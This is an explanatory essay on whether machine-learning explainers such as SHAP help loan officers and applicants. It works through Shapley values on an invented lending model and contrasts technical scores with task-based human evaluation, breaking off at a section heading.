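# Do model explanations serve the people who use them? Interpretive and technical evaluation, and how to test an explainer against SHAP

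## Model explanations, SHAP and the two ways of judging them

Banks and hospitals use machine-learning models to predict things about people, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. The most accurate models are often so complex that even experts struggle to see why an input led to a particular prediction. An explainer is a method for explaining a model's predictions, usually one at a time. Researchers have proposed many explainers but have done much less to find out whether the explanations help the people who receive them.

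The running example is an invented lender whose model estimates, for each loan application, the risk that the applicant will default. Loan officers see that estimate next to a bar chart from SHAP, a widely used family of explainers with roots in game theory. The lender is considering replacing SHAP with an explainer that produces a sentence, such as "with less debt, this application would have had a low predicted risk". Officers would see the sentence on their screens, and rejected applicants would find it in their letters. To decide which explainer is better, the lender could compute scores for both over a weekend without talking to anyone. Or it could test whether officers catch more mistaken records with one than with the other, and whether applicants know what they could do next. The second approach takes far more work, but the scores may not predict its result.

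### Kinds of explanation

Some models, such as short linear regressions, hardly need an explainer. Anyone with a little training can see from the formula how much weight the model puts on each feature (an input such as income or debt). Random forests and deep neural networks can't be read this way, so researchers have built post-hoc explainers, which work on a model after training. *Rule of Thumb* (2026), a paper on explaining AI systems from partial information, lists several types, including counterfactual explanations and prototypes. Many post-hoc explainers are also model-agnostic, meaning they only need to feed the model different inputs and record its outputs.

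A global explanation covers a model's behaviour in general, while a local one covers a single prediction. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) use the reasons for rejecting a particular loan application as their example of a local explanation. The lender is choosing between local explanations.

The table below lists the main kinds of explanation. The right-hand column gives an example of each for an invented applicant with a low income and high debt, for whom the lender's model predicts a default risk of 0.8.

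| Kind | What it consists of | For the invented applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | A number for each feature's contribution to the prediction | Low income contributed 0.30 to the predicted risk and high debt 0.20 |
| Counterfactual explanation | A change to the input that would have changed the prediction | With low debt, the predicted risk would have been 0.2 |
| Rule | Conditions under which the model gives this prediction | Every application with low income and high debt gets a predicted risk of 0.8 |
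| Example | A similar past case, or one that strongly influenced the model | An earlier applicant with low income and high debt, who defaulted |
| Written narrative | An account in ordinary prose | "The predicted risk is high mainly because of the applicant's low income, and the debt adds to it" |

In practice these kinds of explanation overlap. A narrative is often a feature attribution put into words. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (XAI means explainable AI), Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) showed fraud analysts a bar chart of attributions and written reason codes derived from the same numbers. In other systems the model writes its own justification. *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (Calderon and Reichart, 2024), a survey of interpretability research on language-processing models, therefore classes natural-language explanations as intrinsic to the model rather than post hoc.

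Calderon and Reichart also distinguish between extracting information from a model and explaining it. For them, computing SHAP values only extracts information. Someone creates an explanation by selecting from those values, presenting them and guiding the reader on what they mean. On that view, any comparison the lender runs would also test its bar chart, the chart's labels and the half-hour of training its officers once received. If the lender redrew the chart, it would have a different explanation with the same numbers in it.

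Counterfactual explanations also have practical problems. In *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2020) interviewed people at organisations that had deployed explainers. They report that counterfactuals that are feasible in the real world are hard to find, and that many existing techniques either approximate crudely or return the nearest training example that received the other outcome. A lender's sentence about "less debt" could therefore describe a change that no real applicant could make.

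### Why SHAP is the usual opponent

A new explainer has to beat what people already use, and in finance that is often SHAP. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey run jointly with the Financial Conduct Authority, drew responses from 118 firms. Of those already using AI, 81% used some explainability method. The most popular were feature importance, at 72%, and SHAP, at 64%. Bhatt and colleagues had earlier found that feature attribution was the most common technique in their interviewees' organisations, and that Shapley values were its most common form. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) names SHAP and LIME as the most studied post-hoc methods in research on lending. LIME fits a simple model to the cases around the one it explains.

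SHAP is popular partly for technical reasons. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) attributes its wide adoption in credit risk to its ability to give both local and global explanations. SHAP also has a fast version for models made of decision trees. Gradient boosting, which usually combines many such trees, accounted for 32% of all AI uses reported in the Bank of England survey, more than any other type of model. Calderon and Reichart analysed some 2,000 papers and found that researchers outside language processing tended to choose SHAP and LIME. They think this is probably because the software is easy to apply. These reasons explain why papers that propose a new explainer nearly always compare it with SHAP, but they are not evidence that loan officers do better work with SHAP than without it.

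### The Shapley value, worked through

The Shapley value is a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which applies this rule to model predictions. *Multimodal Insights into Credit Risk Modelling* (2026) describes the approach for lending, where the applicant's feature values are the players and subsets of features are the coalitions. The payoff is the difference between this applicant's prediction and the average prediction.

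A coalition contains the features that count as known. Most models cannot run with a blank where the income should be, so SHAP fills in each absent feature with values from background data, a set of cases that stands for applicants in general, and averages the resulting predictions. Write v(S) for that average when the features in coalition S keep the applicant's own values. With d features in all, the Shapley value of feature i is

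φᵢ = Σ ( |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ) × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

where the sum runs over every coalition S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The right-hand bracket is the amount by which the average prediction moves when feature i joins the coalition. The fraction in front is a weight. Imagine revealing the applicant's features one by one, in every possible order: the weight is the share of those orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. So φᵢ is the average movement that feature i produces, over all the orders in which it could have come to light.

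The lender's invented model has only two features, income and debt, so the calculation is short. It predicts a default risk of 0.8 for low income with high debt, 0.3 for high income with high debt, and 0.2 for low debt at either income level. In the invented background data, half of the applicants have high debt, a fifth have low income, and the two features are independent. The applicant whose prediction is being explained has low income and high debt. These figures give four coalition values.

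- **Nothing known.** A tenth of the background cases combine low income with high debt, a tenth low income with low debt, four tenths high income with high debt and four tenths high income with low debt. The average prediction is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.30.
- **Income known.** Income stays low, and debt is high in half the cases: 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.50.
- **Debt known.** Debt stays high, and income is low in a fifth of the cases: 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.40.
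- **Both known.** The model's prediction for the applicant, 0.80.

Two features can come to light in two orders, and each order carries a weight of one half.

| Order (invented case) | Movement from income | Movement from debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20 | 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 |
| Debt, then income | 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40 | 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10 |
| Average, the SHAP value | 0.30 | 0.20 |

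The starting average and the two SHAP values add up to the prediction (0.30 + 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.80). Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They define two others. Missingness means that a feature absent from the input gets an attribution of zero. Consistency means that if the model changes so that a feature's contribution grows or stays the same whatever the other features are, its attribution does not fall. Their central theorem is that the Shapley value is the only additive attribution with all three properties.

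The theorem holds for a given way of treating absent features but does not determine which one to use. The calculation above fills in debt without regard to income, which is harmless because the two are independent in the invented data. They rarely are in real loan data. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compare eight versions of the Shapley value that differ in what they substitute for an absent feature, so the lender could have drawn several different SHAP charts for the same applicant.

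SHAP values are hard to compute exactly because the number of coalitions doubles with every added feature. A form with twenty items gives more than a million. Kernel SHAP, the model-agnostic version, evaluates a sample of coalitions and estimates the SHAP values by weighted regression. Tree SHAP uses the structure of decision trees to compute them faster.

### What the numbers mean

The lender's chart would show a bar of 0.30 for income and one of 0.20 for debt. Together they add up to the difference between this applicant's prediction, 0.80, and the background average, 0.30. The bars describe how the model's output changes as its inputs become known, for this applicant and relative to this background.

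SHAP values describe how much a model relies on each feature, not what causes people to default. A model uses any pattern that helps it predict, and Bhatt and colleagues' interviewees worried that explanations may reflect spurious correlations. Suppose, in the invented case, that low earners default more often because many of them have irregular work, which the application form does not record. A SHAP value of 0.30 for income would correctly describe the model's reliance on income, but a reader who concluded that low pay itself causes default would be mistaken.

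SHAP values also don't amount to advice. The model predicts 0.3 with high income and the same debt, and 0.2 with low debt and the same income. Changing debt would therefore lower the prediction more, even though income has the larger SHAP value and an applicant who sees its longer bar might reasonably aim for a higher income. The arithmetic is correct, but a SHAP value averages over situations in which the other feature is still unknown, while the applicant needs to know what happens when one feature changes and the other stays the same.

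The average also doesn't show how the features interact. Among applicants with low debt, this model predicts 0.2 whether income is low or high, so low income raises the predicted risk only when debt is high. A loan officer who concluded from the chart that low income adds thirty points to an applicant's predicted risk would be wrong about every applicant with low debt.

For the applicant's question, this partly favors the counterfactual explainer. But it too describes only the model. Paying off the debt would lower the prediction, but it might not make the applicant more likely to repay the new loan. The counterfactual explanation may even be less useful to the officer than the SHAP chart. If a clerk mistyped the applicant's salary, an explanation that mentions only debt gives the officer no reason to check the salary field, whereas the SHAP chart puts income at the top. Which explainer is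 better depends on who is reading and what they are trying to work out.

### Technical and interpretive evaluation

Technical evaluation scores explanations on properties that can be computed from the model, some data and the explanations themselves, without human participants. The property researchers value most is faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does. Some papers call it correctness or fidelity. Other properties include how few features an explanation singles out and how little it changes when the input changes slightly.

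Interpretive evaluation judges explanations by whether they help particular people with an interpretive task, which is something a person must work out about a model or its prediction in order to act. These people fall into two broad groups: practitioners, who build, check or work with the model, as the lender's data scientists and loan officers do, and affected people, whom the model is used to make decisions about. A loan officer may have to work out whether a rejection rests on an error, such as a repaid loan that the credit file still lists as open. The rejected applicant has to work out whether to contest the decision or to change something and apply again.

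An explanation meant for one of these readers can easily be judged by a standard that has nothing to do with them. Bhatt and colleagues tabulate a deployment close to the invented case, in which loan officers received feature attributions for a model of loan repayment. The listed criterion for judging the explanations was completeness, which essentially requires the attributions to add up as they did above. An organisation can check that without asking any officers, and exact SHAP values pass by construction. Local accuracy, missingness and consistency all concern the relation between the numbers and the model, yet *Multimodal Insights into Credit Risk Modelling* holds that these three properties of SHAP "ensure the fairness and reliability of its interpretability". Whether an officer draws the right conclusion from a chart also depends on the officer. Besides their proofs, Lundberg and Lee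 ran user studies on whether SHAP values agree with human intuition, but such agreement doesn't show that the values help an officer catch an error in a file.

Doshi-Velez and Kim divide evaluation more finely, into three levels, and their terms are now common in the field. Functionally grounded evaluation, which is the same as technical evaluation, involves no human subjects and uses a formal definition of interpretability as a proxy for quality. For the lender, it would mean running both explainers on a few thousand past applications and computing scores.

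Application-grounded evaluation, at the other end, is fully interpretive. Real users do the real task, or a shortened version of it. The lender's officers would work through applications with one explainer or the other, and the lender would count the mistaken records they found. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a demanding baseline, which is how well people do the task with explanations written by other people.

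Human-grounded evaluation lies between interpretive and technical evaluation. People, often laypeople, do a simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one. In forward simulation, they see an input and an explanation and must predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they also see the output and must work out what would have to change for the model to give a different one. In a forced choice, they pick the better of two explanations. Involving people does not make a study interpretive, since a forced choice records a preference and includes no interpretive task. Forward simulation might be close to the real work of a data scientist who has to anticipate how the model will treat a new group of customers, but a loan officer can already see the model's output and does not need to predict it. Counterfactual simulation addresses nearly the same question that a rejected applicant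 has.

Doshi-Velez and Kim do not rank the levels from bad to good. Studies with people take time, money and often ethical approval, and they think computed proxies are appropriate when earlier human studies have validated the type of model, when a method is still immature, or when experiments on people would be unethical. Their rule is that "the claim of the research should match the type of the evaluation". If the makers of the new explainer claim only that it reflects the lender's model more accurately than SHAP does, a faithfulness score is the right kind of evidence. If they claim that officers will catch more errors with it, they need a study of officers looking for errors.

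The rule matters because high technical scores don't reliably go together with useful explanations. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested that link in fraud detection and other risk tasks, using 3,735 case reviews by 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts. Standard scores such as faithfulness poorly predicted how clear people found an explanation or how useful it was for their decisions. None of the eight versions of the Shapley value made reviewers more accurate than they were without an explanation, but the explanations consistently made them more confident.

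## The argument for judging explanations by the tasks they support

A technical score that doesn't predict usefulness is a poor one only if explanations should be useful. The argument that they should be has three premises.

1. People produce explanations for a purpose.
2. Purposes differ from person to person, and a person's purpose determines what they have to work out.
3. No technical property guarantees that they will succeed in working it out.
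4. So the standard for an explanation is whether it helps its recipient succeed at that interpretive task.

The first premise seems hard to dispute. In the invented case, the lender pays for an explainer because it expects officers and applicants to do something with the output. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) supports the second premise. It lists five purposes for explanations, including justifying a single decision, exposing faulty reasoning so that someone can correct it, and improving the model. It also separates two questions that a rejected applicant might ask: why the system denied the credit, which is about the model, and why the applicant is not creditworthy, which is about the applicant's finances. An officer checking a file for errors may not be asking either question.

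The third premise holds because technical properties don't depend on the reader. The same SHAP chart, with the same faithfulness score, can lead a data scientist to the right conclusion and a new loan officer to the wrong one. A high score could still make the right conclusion more likely. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* by varying the correctness of explanations in an experiment with 200 participants. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023) reports that popular general-purpose explainers did not improve people's performance on the real use cases that had motivated the explainers.

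The conclusion also relies on an unstated assumption that we should judge a thing made for a purpose by how well it serves that purpose. Few people would dispute this for a hammer, but an explanation usually contains statements, and people may want statements to be true whether or not they can use them. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether to judge statements by their usefulness.

### Pragmatic theories of explanation

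In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Páez (2019) recounts that the first philosophers of explanation, such as Carl Hempel and Wesley Salmon, treated understanding as a psychological by-product that a theory of explanation could ignore. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test* (2018) contrasts theories of this kind, in which an explanation is the correct answer to a question, with pragmatic theories, in which it is a good answer for a particular audience. It argues that pragmatic theories suit explainable AI better, since explanations that users can't understand would defeat the field's purpose.

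In the best-known pragmatic theory, from 1980, Bas van Fraassen treated an explanation as an answer to a why-question and held that context determines which question someone is asking. Suppose an officer in the invented case wonders why the model gave an applicant a default risk of 0.8. If the officer is comparing the applicant with someone who has the same debt but a high income and got 0.3, the answer is income. If the comparison is with someone who has the same income but low debt and got 0.2, the answer is debt. Both answers are true of the model, and nothing in the model determines which one the officer needs.

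Páez nevertheless rejects van Fraassen's theory, along with Peter Achinstein's, because they offer no objectivity. If any explanation that satisfied its audience were good, a pleasing falsehood could qualify. Páez instead makes understanding the aim and accepts that something not strictly true can produce it. A subway map distorts distances and tunnel positions to make it readable, but it has to get the number of lines, stations and intersections right. A simplified model of a black box can work the same way if it fits the original well enough, its makers are open about its limits, and its intended users can understand it.

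This supports the premises better than it supports the conclusion. Páez points out that doctors and parole officers aren't expected to acquire a computer scientist's expertise, so explanations have to differ with the user. But Páez wants users to understand the model, and a task can require much less. An applicant who reads "with less debt, this application would have had a low predicted risk" and pays off a loan may succeed without knowing what the model would do in other cases. Páez thinks that trying out inputs and watching the outputs supports only weak generalisations, and that real counterfactual reasoning requires knowing how the model works. Weak generalisations may be all the applicant needs, but they probably aren't enough for a data scientist who has to foresee how the model will treat next year's customers.

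The philosopher Maya Krishnan doubts that interpretability is worth pursuing for its own sake. Pedeferri (2021) summarises Krishnan's reasons in *Against Interpretability*. First, explaining what caused an output doesn't justify it, just as telling someone which neurons fired doesn't give them the reasons they asked for. Second, people usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as fairness, which they may be able to achieve in other ways. Grote similarly argues in *The Allure of Simplicity* that opacity in medicine is a problem insofar as it may prevent people from making sure that a model generalises, or prevent clinicians and machines from making good decisions together.

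Krishnan does not make a decisive case for abandoning interpretability, but the argument has a practical consequence for the lender. If the aim is to catch mistyped salaries, a program that compares the salary field with the applicant's payslips might do better than either explainer. The lender could find this out by testing how many errors officers catch with each tool, but not by comparing the two explainers' faithfulness scores.

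### The view that explanations exist only in the mind

Some approaches make the more radical assumption that explanations exist only in the human mind and that the observer constructs them. Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025) call this the interpretive paradigm in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*, which sorts explainers by what their makers assume about whether explanations exist and whether anyone can know them. The term resembles "interpretive evaluation" only by coincidence, since that kind of evaluation involves no view about where explanations exist.

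The premise that explanations exist only in the mind leads to the wrong standard for judging them. If it were true, a faithfulness score might have nothing to measure, and explanations could be judged only through people. But the interpretive paradigm, as Mattioli and colleagues describe it, defines a good explanation as one that conforms to human expectations. By that standard, a loan officer who is sure that low income gets applications rejected would be right to approve of a chart with income at the top, even if the model had marked this applicant down for debt. The same chart would fail a test of the officer's task if it led the officer to overlook a repaid loan that the file still lists as open.

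The argument from tasks assumes only that there are facts about what a model does and that different people need different ones. This fits what Mattioli and colleagues call contemporary realism, the view that explanations exist outside the mind but people can study them only from some standpoint. They place SHAP, counterfactual explanations, and the practice of testing an explanation against a task in this category. They warn that comparisons between methods from different paradigms may be meaningless, but by their classification the lender's comparison stays within one paradigm.

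### How often researchers test explanations with people

Researchers who draw on psychology have made a version of this argument for years. In 2017, Tim Miller and two colleagues complained that AI researchers were building explanations for themselves, which they called "the inmates running the asylum". They had looked through 23 papers from a workshop on explainable AI. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) reports that only one of the 23 built on relevant social science and none included any empirical testing. Miller's 2019 review of the social sciences stresses that people ask why one thing happened rather than another and expect a selection of causes in reply.

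*Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) offers a much larger count. It argues that the field has worked in the wrong order, developing methods before settling what explanations are for and how to tell whether they work. Srinivas (2026), in *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, traces the paper to a 2023 workshop on applications of explainable AI, whose organisers were surprised by how few application papers they received.

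To document this, the team collected 617 papers on explainability from six editions of three leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answered twenty yes-or-no questions about what each paper claims. Averaged over the six editions, 77% of the papers claimed a new method as their main contribution, 56% claimed to test faithfulness, 11% claimed to include a user study and 11% claimed to formally define what explainability involves. 76% claimed to demonstrate a concrete benefit, such as debugging a model or improving its performance, so most of these papers must have done so without a user study.

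The 11% figure for user studies is rough. The team checked 25 of the language model's answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them, and a 12% error rate could badly distort a share that small. The share barely changes between conference editions, from 9% to 11%, but it would also be stable if the language model made the same kind of mistake every time.

The 11% share of papers with user studies also depends on the mix of papers counted. Only a quarter were primarily about post-hoc explanations of black-box models. Half were about models that are interpretable by design, and 19% were about mechanistic interpretability, which studies the internal computations of neural networks and often isn't meant for users. The share could be higher among papers that promise to help users. The same procedure also gave higher shares at neighbouring conferences in 2025, about 19% for computer vision and 20%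 for language processing.

Suh and colleagues arrive at a far lower figure because they counted something else. They searched titles and abstracts in the Scopus database and found 18,254 papers with terms such as "explainable AI", of which 253 also had a phrase such as "user test" or "human evaluation". They read those 253 and found that 128 had tested their method with people, which is 0.7% of the 18,254. This calculation treats every paper outside the 253 as having no human evaluation, so it misses studies that the title and abstract don't mention or describe in other words. The true share is probably higher, though Suh and colleagues note that even a tenfold error would bring it only to 7%.

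In *Position: Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies*, Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025) examined 607 papers, all of which included user studies. Their figures therefore can't show how common such studies are, but they give some evidence of their quality. Most of the studies fell short on points such as reproducibility, comparison with a baseline and the use of placebo explanations, which look like explanations but carry no information about the model. The participants and settings were also not much like real users and real applications.

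| Review | Papers counted | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 explainability papers from six conference editions | 11% claimed to include a user study |
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 papers with explainability terms in the title or abstract | 128 (0.7%) mentioned human evaluation there and had carried it out |
| Pičulin and colleagues | 607 papers, all with user studies | Most had serious weaknesses in design or reporting |

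Even the studies in the first two rows may not be interpretive evaluations. Suh and colleagues found that many of the 128 papers they examined only asked participants whether they thought something was explainable, or which of two explanations was more explainable when one was obviously worse. Thirteen did not report how many people took part. The share of papers that test whether explanations help the right people with a real task must therefore be smaller than either count suggests.

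Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used post-hoc explainers, 24 of them in academia. Feature attribution was again the most common choice, with 24 users. Eighteen respondents had chosen their method partly because it was easy to implement or well documented, and only ten because rigorous research supported it. To check whether the explanations were correct, fifteen compared them with expert knowledge, twelve used a quantitative metric and four ran a user study, while eight had not checked. Fifteen said they didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation, and fifteen had trouble understanding the results or explaining them to end users.

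Even so, 26 of the 34 said that the explainer had helped them moderately or significantly. Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that satisfied users may have been more likely to respond, and that earlier research found practitioners enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood. They also write that practitioners ignore the metrics because nobody has shown that the metrics matter for practitioners' work. That is a reasonable guess, but none of the survey's listed questions asked why people had not used a metric.

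Moshkovitz and colleagues answer three objections to their programme. One is that many existing methods are so flawed that researchers should discard them and try new ones before building any theory. They reply that foundations can be goals and evaluations for future methods rather than theorems about current ones. Another objection is that quick, unrigorous methods may help practitioners sooner. They answer that firm principles could bring larger and more lasting gains, which is plausible, though they don't show it.

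The argument is strongest against the suggestion that consensus will emerge from tinkering, as it did in deep learning, where working methods came before theory. Deep learning researchers could watch predictive performance improve. Explainability researchers have no comparable signal of progress, but success at the tasks that explanations support could provide one.

*Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, a blog post, argues that dozens of position papers have described what the field lacks too vaguely for researchers to know when they have supplied it. The post introduces *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) as a decision-theoretic alternative. Moshkovitz and colleagues offer a five-point checklist: a precise objective, testable claims, a faithfulness test suited to the objective, a real application, and an evaluation with users in the intended setting. Srinivas concedes that the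 team's own papers don't necessarily meet it.

### Objections to the argument

The three objections that Moshkovitz and colleagues answer are about the order in which researchers should work. Other objections challenge the premises, and the most obvious is that people can be fooled. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, warn that false but convincing explanations lead to unsupported confidence in AI. Judging explanations by their success with users may seem to reward explanations that are convincing but false.

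A placebo explanation can appear to work when a lender measures the wrong thing. Suppose the lender's model is right about 90% of applications, and its officers, working alone, are right about 80%. The lender gives the officers polished charts filled with random numbers, which impress them so much that they accept every prediction the model makes. Their accuracy rises to 90%, so the charts appear to have helped.

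But the officers' interpretive task was to find the applications that the model gets wrong, and now they find none, so the placebo fails that task completely. The reply to the objection is therefore to define success by what the person has to work out, and to include enough cases in which the model is wrong. This doesn't remove the problem entirely, because a false explanation can still pass if its mistakes happen not to matter in the cases tested.

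People are also poor judges of what helps them. In Oliveira e Silva and colleagues' study, reviewers became more confident without becoming more accurate. This is a good reason to measure whether users do better with an explanation rather than ask whether they like it.

A harder problem is that task results may not transfer. A result from one lender's officers may not hold at another bank, or at the same bank after it retrains the model, whereas anyone can recompute a faithfulness score overnight. If purposes and readers differ as much as the second premise implies, we should expect task results to generalize poorly. The standard therefore takes more work to apply, but that is no reason to reject it, because an easier measurement of something else is not a substitute. Faithfulness scores also generalize less well than they seem to. Moshkovitz and colleagues note that the common tests measure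 different things, so a method can pass some and fail others.

Moshkovitz and colleagues compromise by treating each technical property as a hypothesis about a particular task. If the lender found in several studies that officers caught more errors with charts of five bars than with charts of twenty, it could then choose between charts by counting bars. The researchers say that such proxies cannot fully replace studies with people. The lender would still have to check occasionally that the relationship held, particularly after a change of model or staff.

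Another objection is that some researchers study the inside of neural networks to understand them, with no loan officer in mind, and it would be odd to call their work a failure because it helped none. It is better to limit the argument's scope than to reply that science is also a purpose and the scientist a user, because if every purpose counts, the first premise excludes nothing. Moshkovitz and colleagues limit the scope by aiming their criticism mainly at methods that claim to be useful to stakeholders and exempting research on model internals whose primary goal is scientific understanding.

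The exemption ends when someone claims a practical benefit. Sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into parts that people can more easily label, are a scientific instrument, but researchers have also proposed using them to steer what models do. Moshkovitz and colleagues cite studies in which sparse autoencoders were worse at steering than simpler methods.

The strongest objection is that people may be mistaken about what they need, or that someone else may define their needs for them. Martens and colleagues imagine a credit officer who is convinced that income is the only possible reason for a rejection and therefore ignores a model that would improve the bank's lending. An explanation that catered to this conviction would give the officer what they want but harm their work. The interpretive task therefore has to be what a person needs to work out to act well, which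 may differ from what they ask for.

The lender also has its own interests, and might decide that the purpose of a rejection letter is to keep complaints down, then choose whichever explainer does that. In another of Martens and colleagues' examples, a bank tells a rejected woman that a higher income, ten more years in her job and a smaller loan would together have changed the decision, but deliberately leaves out that being male would have changed it too. The explanation could be entirely true of the model, so a faithfulness score wouldn't reveal the omission. A task test would reveal it only if someone had defined the applicant's task as finding out whether she had grounds to contest the decision. The argument can be used to judge an explanation once the task is fixed, but not to decide whose task should count. That depends on what the lender owes its applicants, which is a question for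 law and ethics.

### When an explanation has to be faithful

If success at a task is the standard, faithfulness has no special status, and researchers disagree about how faithful explanations need to be. Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) argues that post-hoc explanations are often unreliable and can mislead, and recommends models whose workings people can read directly. Sarkar, by contrast, argues that models can be useful even when both the model and the explanation are incorrect. Moshkovitz and colleagues say faithfulness is typically necessary but rarely sufficient. Each position is defensible for some tasks.

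An explanation has to be faithful whenever someone acts on its claims about the model. If the lender's letter wrongly says that less debt would have lowered the predicted risk, the applicant may pay off a loan and get the same prediction again. If it cites unstable employment, which the model doesn't use, as in one of Martens and colleagues' examples, the applicant may contest the wrong thing. The same holds for a data scientist looking for a fault in the model or an auditor checking whether it uses gender. But the explanation only has to be faithful about what the task depends on, just as a subway map has to be right about the stations but not the distances. For an applicant who can reduce their debt, a true sentence about debt is enough, even though it leaves out everything else the model does.

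For a new officer who wants a general sense of how the model treats applications, faithfulness is one aim among several. A complete account would be too long to read, and a short one will be wrong about some applicants. Moshkovitz and colleagues note that explanations which summarise a model's behaviour are often less than strictly faithful so that they can be more usable, and that we can judge whether this is acceptable only by considering the task. The lender might accept a summary that is wrong about a few unusual applications if officers use it only to get a general sense of the model, but not if they use it to decide which files to check.

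Moshkovitz and colleagues allow in a footnote that an explanation may not need to be faithful when the only question is whether to rely on a particular output. For example, a warning that the recorded salary is far below what the applicant's occupation usually pays could help an officer decide whether to trust a prediction. The warning does not explain how the model works, but it might help the officer catch more typing errors than a perfectly faithful chart would. The lender would go wrong only if it presented the warning as an account of how the model reached its prediction, because an officer might then repeat it to the applicant as the reason for rejection.

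Rejected applicants may also be entitled to the true reason even when they can't act on it. Pedeferri agrees with much of Krishnan's criticism but still wants explainability, partly to protect people's right to know and understand. An applicant rejected for something unchangeable has no next step that an explanation could improve, and a kind falsehood might leave them better off by every measure the lender could take. But if the applicant has a right to know, the letter must still give the true reason.

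## What technical scores measure and what they predict about people

A lender that must give rejected applicants the true reason has to check its explanations against its model. Applicants and loan officers can't do this, because they see only the model's output. Technical scores can do part of this check. The main ones measure faithfulness, stability, brevity or agreement with a known right answer.

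### How the main scores work

Faithfulness scores often rely on deletion. The lender removes features from an application one at a time, starting with the one the explanation ranks highest, and records the model's prediction after each removal. As in SHAP, removing a feature means replacing its value with another one. If the ranking is right, the prediction should change quickly.

SHAP ranked the invented applicant's income (0.30) above their debt (0.20). If the lender replaces deleted values with values from its background data, the coalition values worked out earlier are all the test needs. The average prediction is 0.40 without the applicant's income, 0.50 without their debt and 0.30 without either.

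| Order of deletion (invented case) | Start | After one deletion | After two | Average after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt (SHAP's order) | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Debt, then income | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

A lower average is better here because it means the predicted risk fell faster, so SHAP's order scores better. With only two features, this result was guaranteed, because the difference between the two SHAP values always equals the difference between the predictions after deleting one feature or the other. With more features it isn't guaranteed, but a deletion test that fills in absent features the way SHAP does still shares SHAP's assumptions, and the developers of a rival explainer could fairly object to that.

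Now suppose the lender replaces deleted values with those of a good applicant, who has a high income and low debt. The model predicts 0.3 with income replaced, 0.2 with debt replaced, and 0.2 with both replaced. Deleting debt first gives an average of 0.20, against 0.25 for deleting income first, so the same SHAP chart for the same model now fails the test it just passed.

An insertion test does the reverse, starting with every feature replaced and restoring the applicant's own values in order of importance. The prediction should recover quickly. With the background data, restoring features in SHAP's order raises the prediction from 0.30 to 0.50 and then 0.80, while the opposite order raises it only to 0.40 after the first step.

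Stability scores compare the explanations of two nearly identical inputs. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues use

‖φ(x + ε) − φ(x)‖ / ( |f(x + ε) − f(x)| + δ )

where φ is the list of SHAP values, f the model, ε a small change to the input x, and δ a small number that prevents division by zero. The top measures how far the explanation moves and the bottom how far the prediction moves. A high value could warn the lender that two applicants whose salaries differ by a few pounds would get different reasons for rejection. But the lender could also get a perfect score by printing the same chart for everyone.

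For sparsity, the same researchers add up the absolute SHAP values and divide by the square root of the sum of their squares. The invented applicant's chart gets 0.50 / 0.36, or about 1.39. A chart with a single bar would get 1, and one with two equal bars 1.41, so lower values mean a more selective chart. The score helps a designer who worries about crowded screens. It can't reveal a false explanation, because it is calculated from the SHAP values without checking them against the model.

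The remaining kind of score requires a known right answer, which researchers usually create themselves. In one experiment in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021), researchers labeled reviews positive or negative at random. They then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in the positive reviews and to "a" in the negative ones. A model trained on these reviews was over 97% accurate, and because the labels were random, it could only have learned them from the articles. Yet the articles received just 8.6% of the model's attention, which is close to their 7.9% share of the words. Attention scores are internal weights on words that people sometimes read as an explanation, but here they were almost useless as one. Readers would have had no way of noticing this with ordinary reviews, where the right answer isn't known.

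Technical scores are best used to check the algorithm that generates explanations. In *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, Sokol and Vogt (2024) propose testing that algorithm mainly by computation, and using user studies to test how a system presents the explanations. This division makes sense because a loan officer can tell whether a chart is confusing but not whether its numbers are right.

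Real data rarely come with a known correct explanation, and some researchers have used human judgement instead. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021) describes papers that present examples matching human understanding as evidence that their method is better, and others that compare attributions with human labels for individual words. *AttributionLab* (2023) warns that the model may be using different features from those a person would use.

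### Why two faithfulness scores can disagree

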